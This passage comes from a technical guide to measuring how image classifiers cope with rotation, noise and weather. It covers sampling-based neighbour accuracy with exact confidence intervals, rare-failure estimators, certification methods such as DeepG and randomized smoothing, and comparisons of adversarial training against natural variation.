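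The evaluator should complete the second step before seeing any results. An evaluator who keeps drawing neighbours until the score passes 0.75 will tend to report a score that is too high. A similar bias arises when someone tests many photographs and reports the lowest scores, because some of them will be low partly by chance. Rescoring the selected photographs with fresh samples of neighbours avoids this.

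*Double Down on Defense* (2026), which is about image fingerprints used to recognise known pictures, uses one set of noisy samples to find the most common output and a separate set to estimate how likely that output is.

When comparing two classifiers on the same photograph, it is better to give both the same neighbours. Otherwise, one might score lower only because it was tested on more of the difficult angles.

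### How far the estimate may be off

If the draws are independent, the standard error of the estimate, which measures its typical distance from the true score, is

√(A(x)(1 − A(x)) / m)

For a true score of 0.75, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.06 with 50 neighbours and 0.11 with 15. Halving the error takes four times as many neighbours. The error is largest when the true score is 0.5 and shrinks as the true score approaches 0 or 1, where nearly all neighbours give the same result.

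Errors of this size matter when the true score is near a threshold. Suppose a photograph has a true score of 0.80 and the threshold is 0.75. With 50 neighbours, the estimate has a 19% chance of falling below the threshold and making the photograph look weak. With 15 neighbours, the chance is 35%. Over a whole dataset, such mistakes also affect how many inputs appear weak, which a later section covers.

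Zhong and colleagues used 50 neighbours in one of their tools for detecting weak inputs and 15 in another. They chose these numbers for the tools' overall performance, not for precision on any one image. The first tool did about as well with 25 neighbours as with 200. The second must generate neighbours for every image it receives, so they stopped at 15, when adding more was producing much smaller gains.

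Han and colleagues found that, for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimate took about 10,000 noisy copies per image to settle. At a true score of 0.75, that many copies give a standard error of 0.004. The gap between 15 and 10,000 copies reflects different aims, since a rough score can be enough to rank thousands of images but is little use for judging a single image near the threshold.

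Scoring an input this way is often quick. On CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues measured an average of 0.031 milliseconds to create and classify one neighbour, working in batches of 100. At that rate, 50 neighbours for each of the 10,000 test images would take about 16 seconds, and 10,000 neighbours for each would take about 52 minutes. The networks and images were small, and a larger model or a generator that renders snow would take much longer.

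### Exact confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range of true scores that fit the observed result. The textbook method extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and calculates the standard error from that estimate. It assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve, which fails badly when the sample is small or the score is close to 0 or 1. If the classifier labels all 50 sampled neighbours correctly, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, even though the true score could be lower.

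*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this interval's chance of containing the true value is erratic, and that the usual rules about when to trust it are misleading. *Position* (2025) makes a similar case about tests of language models and recommends against bell-curve intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

When the draws are independent and each has the same probability of success, the number of correct neighbours follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson method uses that distribution directly to compute a confidence interval for a single input, so there is no need to fit a distribution to the scores. Zhong and colleagues suggested such a fit, for example with a folded normal, but left confidence intervals to future work.

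Suppose that a classifier labels 38 of 50 neighbours correctly (76%). The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 61.8% to 86.9%. If the true score were 61.8%, the chance of 38 or more correct labels would be 2.5%, and if it were 86.9%, the chance of 38 or fewer would be the same. For 12 correct out of 15 (80%), the interval runs from 51.9% to 95.7%. Both intervals contain 75%, so neither result shows whether the input is weak at a threshold of 0.75.

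To settle that question, an evaluator can use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. If K of m neighbours are correct, the lower limit is the 5th percentile of a Beta(K, m − K + 1) distribution, which most statistical software can compute. With 50 neighbours, at least 43 must be correct to show that the score is above 0.75. To show that it is below 0.75, using the corresponding upper limit, at most 31 can be correct. If the count is from 32 to 42, the evaluator can report the input as undecided or draw a larger fresh sample.

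Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because, whatever the true score, at least 95% of such intervals will contain it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that these intervals tend to be wide and often contain the true value noticeably more than 95% of the time. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is usually shorter but can contain the true value somewhat less than 95% of the time. For 38 correct out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 62.6% to 85.7%, about two percentage points narrower than the exact interval. For a safety claim, the guaranteed coverage of the exact interval probably matters more than this small reduction in width.

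### When no neighbour fails

The exact calculation is simplest when every neighbour is correct. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of m correct labels in a row is (1 − q)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

With 50 neighbours, q is 5.8%, so a classifier that labels all 50 correctly could still fail on about one neighbour in 17. The two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% risk on each side, has an upper limit of 7.1%, so a report should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided. The one-sided limit is close to 3/m, or 6% for 50 neighbours.

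| Neighbours, all correct | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 neighbours, all classified correctly. If one is misclassified, the evaluator needs about 4,700 in total. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) note in *CC-Cert* that a limit of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 neighbours without a failure. At 95% confidence, it takes about 30,000. The number of neighbours needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so plain sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. The next section covers faster estimators and proofs.

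### Random draws, grids and video frames

Random draws work well for estimating a probability because they follow the evaluator's chosen distribution. If slight tilts are common in that distribution, they will be common in the sample. The standard error also does not depend on how many kinds of change are involved, so fifty random neighbours estimate a true score of 0.75 equally well whether they vary only in angle or in angle, position and brightness.

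A grid of evenly spaced values is often better than random sampling for finding a failure. Suppose a classifier fails only within a band 2.5 degrees wide, somewhere between −30 and 30 degrees. A grid of 31 angles has gaps of 2 degrees, so at least one angle must land in the band. With 31 random angles, there is a 27% chance that none will. Pautov and colleagues drew random transformations to bound the probability of failure, and tried a grid of 20 values of each transformation to estimate how many images the classifier would label correctly every time.

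The same grid would also estimate the average quite well in this example. The band covers 4.2% of the range and would contain one or two of the 31 angles, so the estimated failure rate would be 3.2% or 6.5%. For a single uniformly distributed variable, a fine grid often comes closer to the true average than the same number of random draws. However, the grid gives the same answer every time, so repeating it does not reveal the error, and the binomial interval does not apply.

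Grids also grow quickly. Adding ten brightness levels to the 775 combinations of angle and shift that Engstrom and colleagues tried would make 7,750 combinations. A coarser grid needs fewer evaluations but can miss failures confined to a narrow range.

Neighbours taken from one video are not independent. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so if a passing shadow makes the classifier fail on one frame, it will probably fail on the next. If the results for any two of m frames have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same, their average is about as precise as one from m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent neighbours. With 20 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two, so a binomial interval calculated for 20 neighbours would be far too narrow.

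If the neighbourhood consists of exactly those 20 frames, testing them all gives the neighbour accuracy with no sampling error. An interval is needed when the frames are used to estimate accuracy over all the views a camera might have recorded at about that time. For that estimate, more frames from the same few seconds would add little information, whereas separate recordings of the same scene, each with its own camera movement and lighting, would be closer to independent draws.

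## When sampling is not enough: rare failures, fast approximations and proofs

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare failures, and even a large sample may miss one. Other methods can estimate tiny failure rates, replace most of the sampling with a formula, or prove that a whole range of neighbours contains no failure. They need more information than plain sampling does, such as the classifier's internal scores or an exact mathematical description of the change.

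### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Multi-level splitting expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each of which an evaluator can estimate with an ordinary sample. Kahn and Harris introduced it in 1951, in work on particle transmission. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a later use in estimating how often self-driving software fails. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

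The method needs a score that shows how close the classifier is to failing on a neighbour. Webb and colleagues use the function s from their definition of failure probability, which is negative while the original prediction holds and reaches zero when another class draws level. (To estimate neighbour accuracy, one would use the correct class instead of the original prediction.) For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at zero, the failure probability is

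P[s ≥ 0] = P[s ≥ L₁] × P[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × P[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁]

where the vertical bar means "given that". The procedure chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N neighbours at random and compute s for each.
2. Set the level at the score that the top tenth of them reach, or at zero if that score is above zero.
3. Discard the neighbours below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
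4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. This turns the duplicates into a fresh sample of neighbours above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares of neighbours that reached each level.

A run with 10,000 neighbours might go like this:

| Round | Level | Share reaching it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
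| 1 | −8.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −5.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −3.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.000003 |

The estimated failure rate is three in a million. A plain sample of 10,000 neighbours would have a 3% chance of containing at least one failure, whereas this run ends with about 3,000 failing neighbours that a developer can inspect.

But every small step requires another run of the classifier. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 neighbours and 1,000 steps for each, so each round of moves took 10 million runs. The example has five rounds, or 50 million runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would find about 150 failures, enough for a fair estimate. Splitting is more useful when failures are rarer. At a rate of three in 100 billion, it needs about ten rounds of moves, or 100 million runs, while plain sampling would need about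 33 billion draws to expect a single failure.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. They used 500 sets of inputs, 172 of which contained inputs that the network got wrong. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per set missed eight of the 172. Splitting found failures in all 172 and none in the other 328, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. They also ran splitting on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Each estimate took five to fifteen minutes and agreed with plain sampling, which took about an hour.

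With too few steps, the copies stay close to the few survivors they came from, which makes the estimate less accurate. About 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST digits, but CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many pixel values, needed more.

The score also has to rise gradually towards failure. If a classifier is confident at every angle except in one narrow band, the first sample may contain no angle near it, and later rounds will then concentrate elsewhere. This could matter for rotation, because Engstrom and colleagues found failures in separate bands of angles. Webb and colleagues tested splitting on pixel changes and car trajectories, not on rotations.

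If no neighbour fails, the level never reaches zero and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, which doesn't prove that no failure exists. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A probability that small depends entirely on the assumed noise distribution, and no number of real photographs could confirm it.

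Splitting needs no access to the classifier beyond its output scores. Zhang and colleagues consider it especially useful when robustness is very high, but note that later estimators are more efficient if they can also use the network's internal workings.

### A formula in place of the sample

For Gaussian pixel noise, Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling. They replace the classifier near the input with a linear one, for which they can calculate the chance that noise changes the label. With two classes, let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other class. The label changes when g falls below zero, and the estimated probability that it stays the same is

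p = Φ( g(x) / (σ‖∇g(x)‖₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and ∇g(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast g changes with each pixel value. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Dividing g(x) by the length of the gradient gives the distance from the image to the boundary between the classes, assuming the boundary is flat. The formula compares that distance with the size of the noise.

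Suppose g(x) is 2 and the gradient has length 10, so the boundary is 0.2 away. With σ = 0.1, the label stays the same with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. With σ = 0.2, this falls to Φ(1), or 84.1%.

The label usually survives noise with σ = 0.1, even when the boundary is only 0.2 away. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies about 5.5 from the original, but almost all of that distance runs parallel to the boundary. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and its standard deviation is just 0.1.

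With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, and one noisy copy can cross several at once, so adding up the separate probabilities would count such copies more than once. If noise crosses each of two boundaries with probability 2.3%, the total chance of failure can range from 2.3%, when the boundaries coincide, to 4.6%, when they lie on opposite sides of the image. Han and colleagues account for this overlap by using a multivariate normal distribution based on the angles between the boundaries. For CIFAR-10, this distribution has nine dimensions, one per wrong class, while the noise has 3,072.

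The linear replacement comes from one of two estimators. The Taylor estimator uses the classifier's scores and gradient at the image itself. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages the scores and gradients over several noisy copies, so it fits the region where the noise falls.

The difference matters when the boundary curves. In the example above, suppose that g also drops by 0.03 times the squared length of the noise. This doesn't change the score or gradient at the image, so the Taylor estimate is still 97.7%. But the noise in nearly every copy has a squared length of about 31, which lowers g by about 0.92 on average. The MMSE estimator accounts for this drop and gives Φ(1.08), or 86%, which is close to the true value.

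That example has the same curvature in every direction, which is the best case for the MMSE estimator. Han and colleagues bounded the errors of both estimators for classifiers with quadratic boundaries. The Taylor estimator's bound grows with the greatest curvature in any direction, and the MMSE estimator's bound grows with the gap between that curvature and the average. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, the MMSE estimator was more accurate than the Taylor estimator. Both were more accurate with less noise, and the MMSE estimator stayed accurate at higher noise levels on networks trained to be robust, which tend to be closer to linear.

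For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics processor (GPU), plain sampling with 10,000 noisy copies per image took about 20 minutes, or 2.4 milliseconds per copy. The Taylor estimator took 2 seconds, and the MMSE estimator, with five noisy copies per image, took 6 seconds. At the speed that Zhong and colleagues reached by working in batches, sampling the same 500,000 copies would take about 16 seconds. The networks and machines differed, but the estimators' speed advantage over batched sampling may be much smaller than their advantage in this test.

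Han and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's confidence could be used to estimate robustness without extra computation, and found that it gave a poor estimate. Confidence on the original image is a single number, so it can't reflect how much noise will be added.

These estimators are for pixel noise and don't directly apply to rotation or fog. The formula requires noise that is Gaussian or made up of many small independent changes whose sum is close to Gaussian. A rotation instead changes all the pixels together, along a curved path set by one angle. An evaluator could approximate g as linear in the angle, but a line crosses zero only once, so it could not represent several separate bands of failure. Even for pixel noise, the estimators don't indicate when the linear approximation is poor, so it makes sense to check some of the images by sampling.

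### Proving that no rotation in a range fails

No sample can cover every angle in a range. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) instead calculate limits on each pixel's value over the whole range. Their system, DeepG, splits the range into short intervals and, within each one, encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines.

DeepG can, for example, find a lower bound on the value of one pixel in a handwritten digit that rotates by up to 45 degrees. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and φ is the angle in radians. At φ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. DeepG first finds the line that lies as close as possible below these five points, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line might still rise above the pixel's value at angles that DeepG did not sample. DeepG uses a limit on how fast the value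 can change between samples to show that the line exceeds it by at most 0.10, which includes a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle in the interval.

DeepG passes these lines for all the pixels to a verifier, which works out similar limits for each layer of the network in turn. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class. The lines are loose, so they also admit pictures that no rotation could produce. If one of those pictures might change the label, the proof fails, even if every real rotation is safe.

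Tighter limits on the pixel values allow many more images to be certified. An older method gives each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum over the interval, ignoring that all the pixels depend on the same angle. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, it certified 7.1% of the digits that the network labelled correctly, while DeepG certified 87.8%. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the figures were 28.4% and 87.8%. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 71.2% of unrotated images correctly, so DeepG certified 62.5% of all images.

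Training can make a network easier to certify as well as more robust. Balunović and colleagues tried to certify several MNIST networks for shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. They certified 12.0% of digits for an ordinary network and 46.5% for one trained on shifted digits, although a random search found failures for only 4.0% of digits on the second network. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised the certified share to 77.0%. They explain that the slack in the pixel limits acts like noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

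Scale was the main obstacle. For an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with 558,000 neurons, Balunović and colleagues certified robustness only to rotations of up to 2 degrees, and the verifier took about 28 minutes per image.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made DeepG much faster. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's step-by-step optimisation with direct formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. For 30-degree rotations of MNIST digits, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40 seconds, and both versions certified 98% of digits. For 10-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, it fell from about 40 minutes to 7.6 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the original DeepG can't use a GPU.

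Speed can also improve the proofs, because a faster method makes it practical to use shorter intervals, which give tighter bounds. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of MNIST digits when they cut the rotation range into 6-degree intervals, and 98% with 1-degree intervals. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The TinyImageNet network had no special training for rotation.

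Another approach is to search for the worst case directly. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for the combination of rotation, scaling and other geometric changes that most damages a prediction. The tool took a few seconds on average for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust.

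### Certifying a smoothed classifier

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies a modified classifier instead of the original network. This smoothed classifier makes many randomly changed copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. If that label is far more common than any other, a limited change to the image can't alter the result.

Brightness is the simplest example. Adding 10 to every pixel and then 5 is the same as adding 15. So if an image is brightened by a fixed amount before the smoothed classifier adds its own random brightness changes, the only effect is to shift the distribution of those changes. Li and colleagues can calculate how large this shift can be while the winning label is still guaranteed to stay the same. Similar reasoning applies to contrast, Gaussian blur and translation by whole pixels.

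Rotation doesn't combine so neatly. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees, because each rotation adds a little blur. Li and colleagues get round this by smoothing with Gaussian pixel noise and linking many small norm balls along the path of the rotation:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles.
2. At each of these angles, estimate a lower limit p₁ on the winning label's share of the noisy copies and an upper limit p₂ on the runner-up's share. The smoothed label can't change within an L₂ distance of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).
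3. Calculate an upper limit M on the distance from the image at any angle in the range to the image at the nearest tested angle.
4. If the correct label wins at every tested angle and M is less than the smallest R, the label is correct over the whole range.

For example, with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.64. If M is 0.5, the norm balls overlap and cover every angle. Each ball only has to reach halfway to the next tested angle, whereas a single ball of that size around the upright picture would miss most rotations. In one setting for CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles and calculated M with 200 finer steps between each neighbouring pair.

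The table gives the share of all test images for which each method certified the correct label. The networks differ and the tests used only 100 to 500 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Method | Images | Rotation either way | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | MNIST | 30 degrees | 87.0% |
| Super-DeepG | MNIST | 30 degrees | 98% |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10 | 10 degrees | 62.5% |
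| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | 10 degrees | 65% |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | 10 degrees | 70.6% |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | 30 degrees | 63.6% |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | 5 degrees | 18% |
| TSS | ImageNet | 30 degrees | 30.4% |

The smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled only 46.2% of unrotated photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. When Li and colleagues searched for rotations that caused errors, accuracy fell to 37.8% for the smoothed classifier and 37.0% for the ordinary one. Smoothing therefore barely improved accuracy against the searches they tried, but it provided assurance that no better search could push the smoothed classifier's accuracy below 30.4%.

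The amount of noise, σ, has to suit the task. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 55.6% of unrotated ImageNet photographs correctly, but Li and colleagues could certify only 9.8%. With σ = 1, the figures were 32.2% and 20.0%, both lower than with σ = 0.5.

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence for each image, because Li and colleagues estimate the label shares by sampling. It applies only if the system in use also runs the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction. Li and colleagues also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, so the corners don't affect the prediction.

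These proofs don't cover fog and snow, because no simple formula describes how they change a picture. Li and colleagues could only test their effect. They trained a classifier to handle blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, then ran it on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. It scored 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that offers no guarantee.

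### Allowing a small share of failures

An application may not need a proof that excludes every failure. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) instead limit the failure rate. A classifier is ε-weakened robust at an input if it correctly labels more than a fraction 1 − ε of the norm ball around that input. With ε = 0.01, it must correctly label more than 99% of the images in the ball. The paper also allows several acceptable labels, so mistaking a car for a truck need not count as a failure if a self-driving system would avoid either.

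They prove that deciding this question exactly is PP-complete, which makes it impractical for large networks, so they use a statistical test instead. The test draws images at random from the ball and accepts the input if a large enough share is classified correctly. They set the intended risk of accepting an input that should fail at 0.1%.

The formula published by Huang and colleagues understates the sampling error. It uses p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a single result, where p is the share of correct results. The correct value is √(p(1 − p)), which is much larger when p is close to 1. With ε = 0.01, their procedure draws 891 images and accepts the input if no more than seven fail. A classifier with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about a third of the time, instead of the intended one time in 1,000. An exact binomial calculation would allow no failures among 891 draws.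 The definition is still useful, and an evaluator can test it correctly with the one-sided limits used for neighbour accuracy.

This error makes the results look better than they should, but the statistical test still gave results at much larger radii than full proofs did. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a verifier could usually prove that no failure existed only when the radius was below 2 brightness levels out of 255. At a radius of about 18, the statistical test put the failure rate below 0.1% for 70% of the inputs.

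The definition also applies to inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For one CIFAR-10 network, 4.18% of the misclassified test images passed the test with ε = 0.01 at a radius of about 53, so the network seemed to classify nearly all the inputs around those images correctly.

Huang and colleagues also search for the largest radius at which an input passes, by repeatedly halving the candidate range. The search assumes that the failure rate rises with the radius, which they say is usually true but not proved. That would be risky for rotation, where a wider range of angles can lower the failure rate. The test itself would work for rotation, since it needs only random draws.

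### What each result shows about one photograph

| Method | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, including a corrected ε test | The failure rate is below a stated limit, at a stated confidence | Every error found is a real failure |
| Multi-level splitting | The failure rate is probably tiny, but a failure in an isolated region may remain | There are real failures to inspect, with an estimate of how common they are |
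| Taylor and MMSE estimators | Pixel noise rarely changes the label, if the classifier is nearly linear nearby | Pixel noise often changes the label, on the same condition, but there is no example to inspect |
| DeepG and Super-DeepG | No angle in the range causes an error | A failure may or may not exist |
| TSS | No angle in the range causes the smoothed classifier to err, with 99.9% confidence | A failure may or may not exist |

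Searches tend to overcount the inputs that are completely safe because they can miss failures, while proofs undercount them because they can fail on safe inputs. The two counts can differ widely. Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random versions of each MNIST digit, combining small rotations with changes in size, contrast and brightness. None caused an error, yet DeepG could certify only 34% of the digits, so the true share of safe digits could be anywhere between 34% and 100%.

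A proof also covers only the change its formula describes. DeepG's guarantee for 10 degrees applies to rotation by software, with one way of averaging pixels and filling the corners, but not to a photograph taken with a tilted camera.

Sampling first usually makes sense, because one misclassified angle rules out a proof for the whole range. Proofs can still be useful for parts of the range. If an evaluator divides a 60-degree range into 60 equal intervals and certifies 57 of them, the classifier must be correct on at least 95% of angles drawn uniformly from the range. This gives a guaranteed lower limit on neighbour accuracy, even for a photograph that the classifier gets wrong at some angles.

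## Why natural variation and adversarial perturbation need separate tests

Experiments that test the same networks on both adversarial perturbations and natural variation show that a network that withstands a deliberate attack often fails to cope with changes such as rotation or fog. A developer therefore can't rely on adversarial tests alone to show that a classifier is robust to natural variation.

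### Three tests that share a name

Papers use "robustness" for the results of at least three tests. An adversarial test searches a norm ball for any pixel change that causes an error, and counts the images for which it finds none. A noise test adds random values to the pixels. A natural-variation test rotates, shifts, blurs or fogs the image.

An evaluator can score robustness to noise or natural variation by the average or the worst case among the variants tested, but an adversarial test measures only the worst case. Adversarial accuracy and average accuracy in fog therefore differ in both the kind of image and the kind of score, and either difference could explain a gap between them.

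Even the worst of 100 noisy copies does much less damage than an attack because, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained, random pixel changes mostly cancel out.

Papers don't always separate the two tests. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* defines its score over a norm ball but applies it to natural changes such as motion blur, which can easily move an image far outside a small ball.

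### Rotations and shifts after adversarial training

Engstrom and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training on pixel changes. At each step, adversarial training searches for a change that makes the network do badly on a training image, then adjusts the network to do better on the changed image. In symbols, it looks for

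min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ are the network's parameters, δ is the pixel change, and γ is the radius of the norm ball. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability.

Engstrom and colleagues then rotated and shifted the test images within the common range of 30 degrees and 3 pixels. They tried one random draw per image, the worst of ten random draws, and the full grid of 775 combinations. They also tested a third network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

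| Training | Originals | One random draw | Worst of ten | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to these results. The adversarially trained network labelled fewer randomly rotated and shifted images correctly than the standard network did. Its accuracy fell by less, 22 points compared with 32, but it started 12 points lower. On the grid, adversarial training raised accuracy by about 3 points, and the network still failed on 94% of the images. Training on random rotations and shifts, with no search for bad cases, raised accuracy by 56 points.

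On MNIST, adversarial training made the network less robust to rotations and shifts. Accuracy under random rotations and shifts fell from 94.2% to 88.0%, and the share of digits classified correctly at every rotation and shift in the grid fell from 26.0% to 1.2%. For shifts alone, that share fell from 89.8% to 34.1%. A shift of a few pixels usually moves an image far outside the norm ball, so adversarial training did not include such images.

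Engstrom and colleagues also applied pixel attacks to rotated and shifted images, and the losses in accuracy roughly added up. For example, if a pixel attack alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and a rotation alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50. If both changes caused errors on the same images, the combined loss would be closer to 30. This suggests that the network's weaknesses to pixel attacks and to rotations are largely separate.

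Training on worst-case inputs does work for rotation if the search for them covers rotations. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.2%. On ImageNet, grid accuracy reached 52.8%, compared with 32.9% for training on random transformations and 31.4% for the standard network. Training took about six times as long. When they also took a vote over the network's predictions on several slightly transformed copies of each test image, grid accuracy rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

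### Why gradient search misses bad rotations

Most adversarial tests use the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change with each pixel value. The search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the norm ball whenever a step leaves it. PGD is reliable for pixel changes because searches from different starting points tend to end at similar losses.

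A program can also follow the gradient to search over an angle and two shifts. Engstrom and colleagues ran this search for 200 steps from a random starting point, and the standard CIFAR-10 network still labelled 62.7% of the images correctly, though the grid contained an error for all but 2.8%. A single random draw of the angle and shifts lowered accuracy to 60.9%, so the gradient search did no better than one random draw. The ImageNet results were similar, with accuracy of 63.1% after the gradient search, 63.4% after one random draw and 31.4% on the grid.

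A search that follows the loss uphill can miss the worst rotation or shift because of the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found many low peaks. Suppose the loss has a low peak at 4 degrees, where the label is still correct, and a high peak at 18 degrees, where it is wrong. A search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to 4 and stops, because any small step from there lowers the loss. A search over 3,072 pixel values can usually find another direction that raises the loss, but a search over only an angle and two shifts can get stuck. On MNIST there were fewer low peaks, but large flat areas left the search without a direction to follow.

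The failure can also reverse which network looks more robust. After the gradient search, the adversarially trained network had 33.2% accuracy, so the standard network looked almost twice as robust. On the grid, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate.

Grid search works for a change with three parameters, but it is impractical when every pixel value can change independently, because even two settings for each of 3,072 values would give 2³⁰⁷² combinations. The two kinds of change therefore need different search methods, and an evaluator who uses a standard attack program to test rotation may wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust to it.

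### Adversarial training and random noise

The best evidence that one test might cover another comes from PRBench, for which Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven datasets with 13 training methods. Adversarial training consistently made networks more robust to random noise, usually more so than methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods, since adversarial training also provides robustness to noise.

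The CIFAR-10 test used noise drawn uniformly from a maximum-norm ball, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At a radius of 0.03, about 8 brightness levels out of 255, the standard network scored 97.6% and one trained on PGD attacks scored 99.6%. At 0.12, about 31 levels, the standard network scored 47.1% and the PGD-trained network 94.9%.

Adversarial training also helped against noise, but training on noise gave little protection against adversarial attacks. A network trained on uniform noise scored 99.1% for noise at radius 0.03, but its accuracy under strong attacks was close to zero. The PGD-trained network kept 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

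These results all concern noise inside a norm ball. PRBench's noise scores don't cover rotations, weather or blur, so they don't conflict with the results of Engstrom and colleagues. They also aren't evidence that adversarial training helps when the camera is tilted.

PRBench's noise and adversarial scores are also harder to compare because the noise scores exclude images that the network mislabels before any noise is added, while the adversarial scores count all the test images. A network that labeled only the 100 easiest of 1,000 images correctly would get a noise score of 100% if noise never changed those labels. On CIFAR-10, the exclusion removes 5% of the images for the standard network and 16% for the PGD-trained one, and that 16% probably includes many of the hardest images.

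Multiplying each noise score by the network's accuracy on the originals gives the share of all cases in which both the original and its noisy copy receive the correct label:

| Training | Originals | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
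| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

Zhang and colleagues introduced a variant, KL-PGD, which searches for the pixel change that most alters the network's predicted probabilities, whatever the correct label is.

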